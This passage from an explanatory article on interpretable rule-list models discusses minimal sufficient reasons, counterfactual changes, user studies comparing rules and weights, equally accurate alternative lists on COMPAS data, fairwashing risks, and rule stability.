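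Predictions by the default rule also have sufficient reasons. Case 5 has a high income, high debt and a casual job. No rule in CBA's list matches it, so it gets the default prediction, a refusal. But high debt and a casual job guarantee a refusal, so the lender can give those two facts as the reason instead of saying that no rule applied.

*No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) describes a way to find a sufficient reason by hand. The user starts with the conditions of the rule that fits and then, for every earlier rule that predicts another class, adds the first fact that makes that rule fail. The result is always sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

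In the four-line Florida list, for example, the default predicts "no" for a woman of 19 with no prior offences. The first rule fails because she is female, the second because of her age, and the third because she has no prior offences. The method therefore gives three facts, but her age is unnecessary, since a woman of any age with no prior offences gets the same prediction.

Quoting only the rule that fits can be worse, because its conditions may not be enough to guarantee the prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct a list of six rules and a default in which the minimal reason for one case includes a fact from an earlier rule. That reason also omits one condition of the rule that fits, because a later rule would give the same prediction if that condition were not met.

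Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, proved that finding a minimal sufficient reason for a rule list's prediction is NP-hard, but SAT solvers did it quickly in practice. The researchers built 360 lists from 72 datasets with CN2, an older greedy rule learner. The lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules, and solvers running on a laptop found every minimal reason for every case within the limit of 30 minutes per list. Reasons averaged between 1 and 15.8 conditions, depending on the dataset. The researchers left out CORELS and similar methods because their lists were too short to be interesting for the test. The difficulty therefore mainly concerns long lists like CBA's.

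When Marques-Silva and Ignatiev applied the hand method to CN2 lists, about half the conditions were unnecessary on average in the worst datasets. They conclude that even "interpretable" models need a program to explain them. Requiring every condition to be necessary is a demanding standard, since an explanation with an extra condition is still correct. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) also reports unnecessary conditions in many decision tree paths, and its comparisons include optimal trees from GOSDT. For trees, however, a fast algorithm can remove these conditions.

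Lakkaraju and colleagues preferred unordered rule sets because they avoid the hidden negations of an ordered list, where each rule applies only if the earlier ones do not. But Siala and colleagues show that people can reliably read the reason for a prediction from a rule set only if rules for different classes never match the same case. Widely used programs for learning rule sets do not ensure this.

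### What would change the decision?

A refused applicant may care more about how to reverse the decision. For the applicant in case 5, either paying off debt or finding a steady job would be enough. The applicant in case 9, who has a low income, high debt and a casual job, would need to make two changes.

With a long list, it can be very hard to work out what an applicant would have to change to get a different prediction. The applicant has to match a favourable rule and none of the unfavourable rules above it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved that deciding whether any change would work is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The answers are usually short, though. In the test with 360 lists, the average number of attributes to change was at most 2.8 on every dataset. A lender could therefore have a program find the changes and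 give the applicant a brief answer.

### How well people use rules

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people online to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms described by six attributes. Some were given rules in the form of a small decision tree, some a numerical weight for each attribute, and others a mixture of the two. Each person made 40 predictions, some with the explanation in view and some from memory.

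When people could see the rules, they correctly predicted the network's output 78.7% of the time on mushrooms and 74.8% on wine. When they worked from memory, their accuracy fell to 63.9% on both, compared with 50% for guessing. The tree agreed with the network in 90% of cases, so anyone who followed it perfectly would have scored about 90%. People fell well short of that even though no path in the tree had more than three tests. The researchers had also excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check, so the participants were a selected group.

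Participants then tried to reverse the network's prediction by changing one attribute. On wine, they succeeded 26.8% of the time with rules and 43.6% with weights. On mushrooms, the difference was not significant.

Neither rules nor weights were better in every case. When people could see the explanation, rules worked better than weights on the mushroom data (78.7% against 65.6%), where the relationships were less linear. When people relied on memory, weights worked better than rules on the wine data (72.3% against 63.9%). Earlier studies that Bin Rawshan and colleagues review also have conflicting results on which format people understand better.

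The experiment did not test rule lists, which could be easier or harder to use than trees. A CORELS list is the model itself, so following it correctly always gives the model's prediction. But a rule in a list applies only if no rule above it does, whereas a path in a tree states all its conditions. The large drop when people worked from memory is a good reason to keep even a four-line list in front of the person using it.

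People do much better on simpler questions. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants saw loan and fraud models in four forms: a formula that multiplies several features together and three simplified rules. When asked how one condition affected the prediction, they answered correctly 92% to 100% of the time. This shows that they understood single conditions, but not that they could apply a whole model.

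Preferences differed by profession. People who worked in finance or risk chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and a points system in 29%. AI researchers chose a points system in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. Developers who judge readability by their own taste may therefore choose the wrong format for a bank.

### Equally good lists with different reasons

The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen distance of the best model's error. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out that models with similar accuracy can explain the same data in different ways.

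Among the tied lists for the loan table are the one with three "yes" rules and its opposite, which has "no" rules for low income and high debt, low income and casual work, and high debt and casual work. Both make the same predictions, but they give different reasons:

| Applicant | List with "yes" rules | List with "no" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Case 6, approved | low debt and a steady job | no rule applied |
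| Case 5, refused | no rule applied | high debt and a casual job |

A lender who has to justify refusals would want the list with rules that predict "no", but CORELS may return the other one. Both lists have the same minimal sufficient reasons, because these reasons depend only on a model's predictions and not on how it is written.

With a higher penalty, equally good lists can also give the same applicant different decisions. At λ = 0.15, the best lists have one rule, and approving everyone with a high income, everyone with low debt or everyone with a steady job produces two errors each. These three lists give the same decision only for cases 1, 2, 9 and 10. For the other six applicants, the decision depends on which list is used, and CORELS could certify any of the three as optimal.

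The same happens with real data. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* presents CorelsEnum, a version of CORELS that finds every list within a chosen distance of the best. On 6,489 records from the COMPAS data, with 64 antecedents and at most two rules plus a default, CorelsEnum took about 18 minutes to find 23,354 lists within 15 percentage points of the best. Many of these lists were no better than always predicting "no", so there were fewer useful alternatives than the total suggests.

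For 29% of the people, at least one list within one point of the best list's accuracy gave the opposite prediction. Replacing the best list with a single one of these alternatives changed up to 11% of predictions. A defendant in the 29% could object that a list almost as accurate would have given the opposite prediction, and the certificate of optimality would not settle whether that matters.

Lists slightly further apart in accuracy can differ even more. One list in the study predicts reoffending for people with a juvenile felony who now face a felony charge, and for people with more than three prior offences but no juvenile misdemeanours. Another predicts it for men with any juvenile crime and for people aged 18 to 20 with no prior offences. Their accuracy is 62.5% and 60.9%, but they make different predictions for 32.5% of the people.

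*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* treats the variety of accurate models as an opportunity, since a user can choose the fairest or simplest. The choice was limited on the COMPAS data, where the smallest gap between racial groups in the share of people flagged was about 10 percentage points among lists within one point of the best. The gap fell to about 2 points only when lists up to seven points below the best were allowed.

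Being able to choose among rule lists can also help an organisation hide what it does. *Fairwashing* (2019) uses CORELS to enumerate rule lists and warns about rationalisation, in which a company justifies an unfair black box with a simple model that looks fair. Because a readable list may not be the model that made the decisions, an auditor has to check that the published list reproduces them.

### Do the rules stay the same?

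If a small change in the data produces different rules, a user has less reason to believe that any of them describes a real pattern. Liu measures stability with the Dice–Sørensen coefficient, which is twice the number of rules two models share divided by the total number of rules in both. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no rules.

The ten CORELS lists for Florida were identical except that three of them had the same fourth rule. A three-rule list and a four-rule list therefore score 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86, and the average over all pairs is 0.93. With the larger penalty of λ = 0.02, the average is 1.

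This is an easy test, because any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight ninths of their cases. The Florida data also have few distinct features, which leaves less room for the rules to vary. The CorelsEnum results suggest that in other samples, if many lists are within one point of the best, a modest change in the data can make a different list the best. A user can check for this by training on several random halves of the data and comparing the lists.

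### Features people can recognise

A short rule helps only if people know what its conditions mean. The CORELS search treats "debt = high" and "feature 17 = 1" alike. A miner can also combine features into a condition that separates the classes well but doesn't match anything a loan officer would recognise. *An evaluation of the human interpretability of explanation* cites research finding that intermediate concepts people recognised sometimes helped them work out a logic program's result faster.

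A rule's condition can also depend on the output of another model. "If the credit score is below 600, refuse" is easy to read and apply, but an applicant who does not know how the score was calculated learns little from it. To meet the US disclosure rules, a lender would have to identify the factors that lowered the score.
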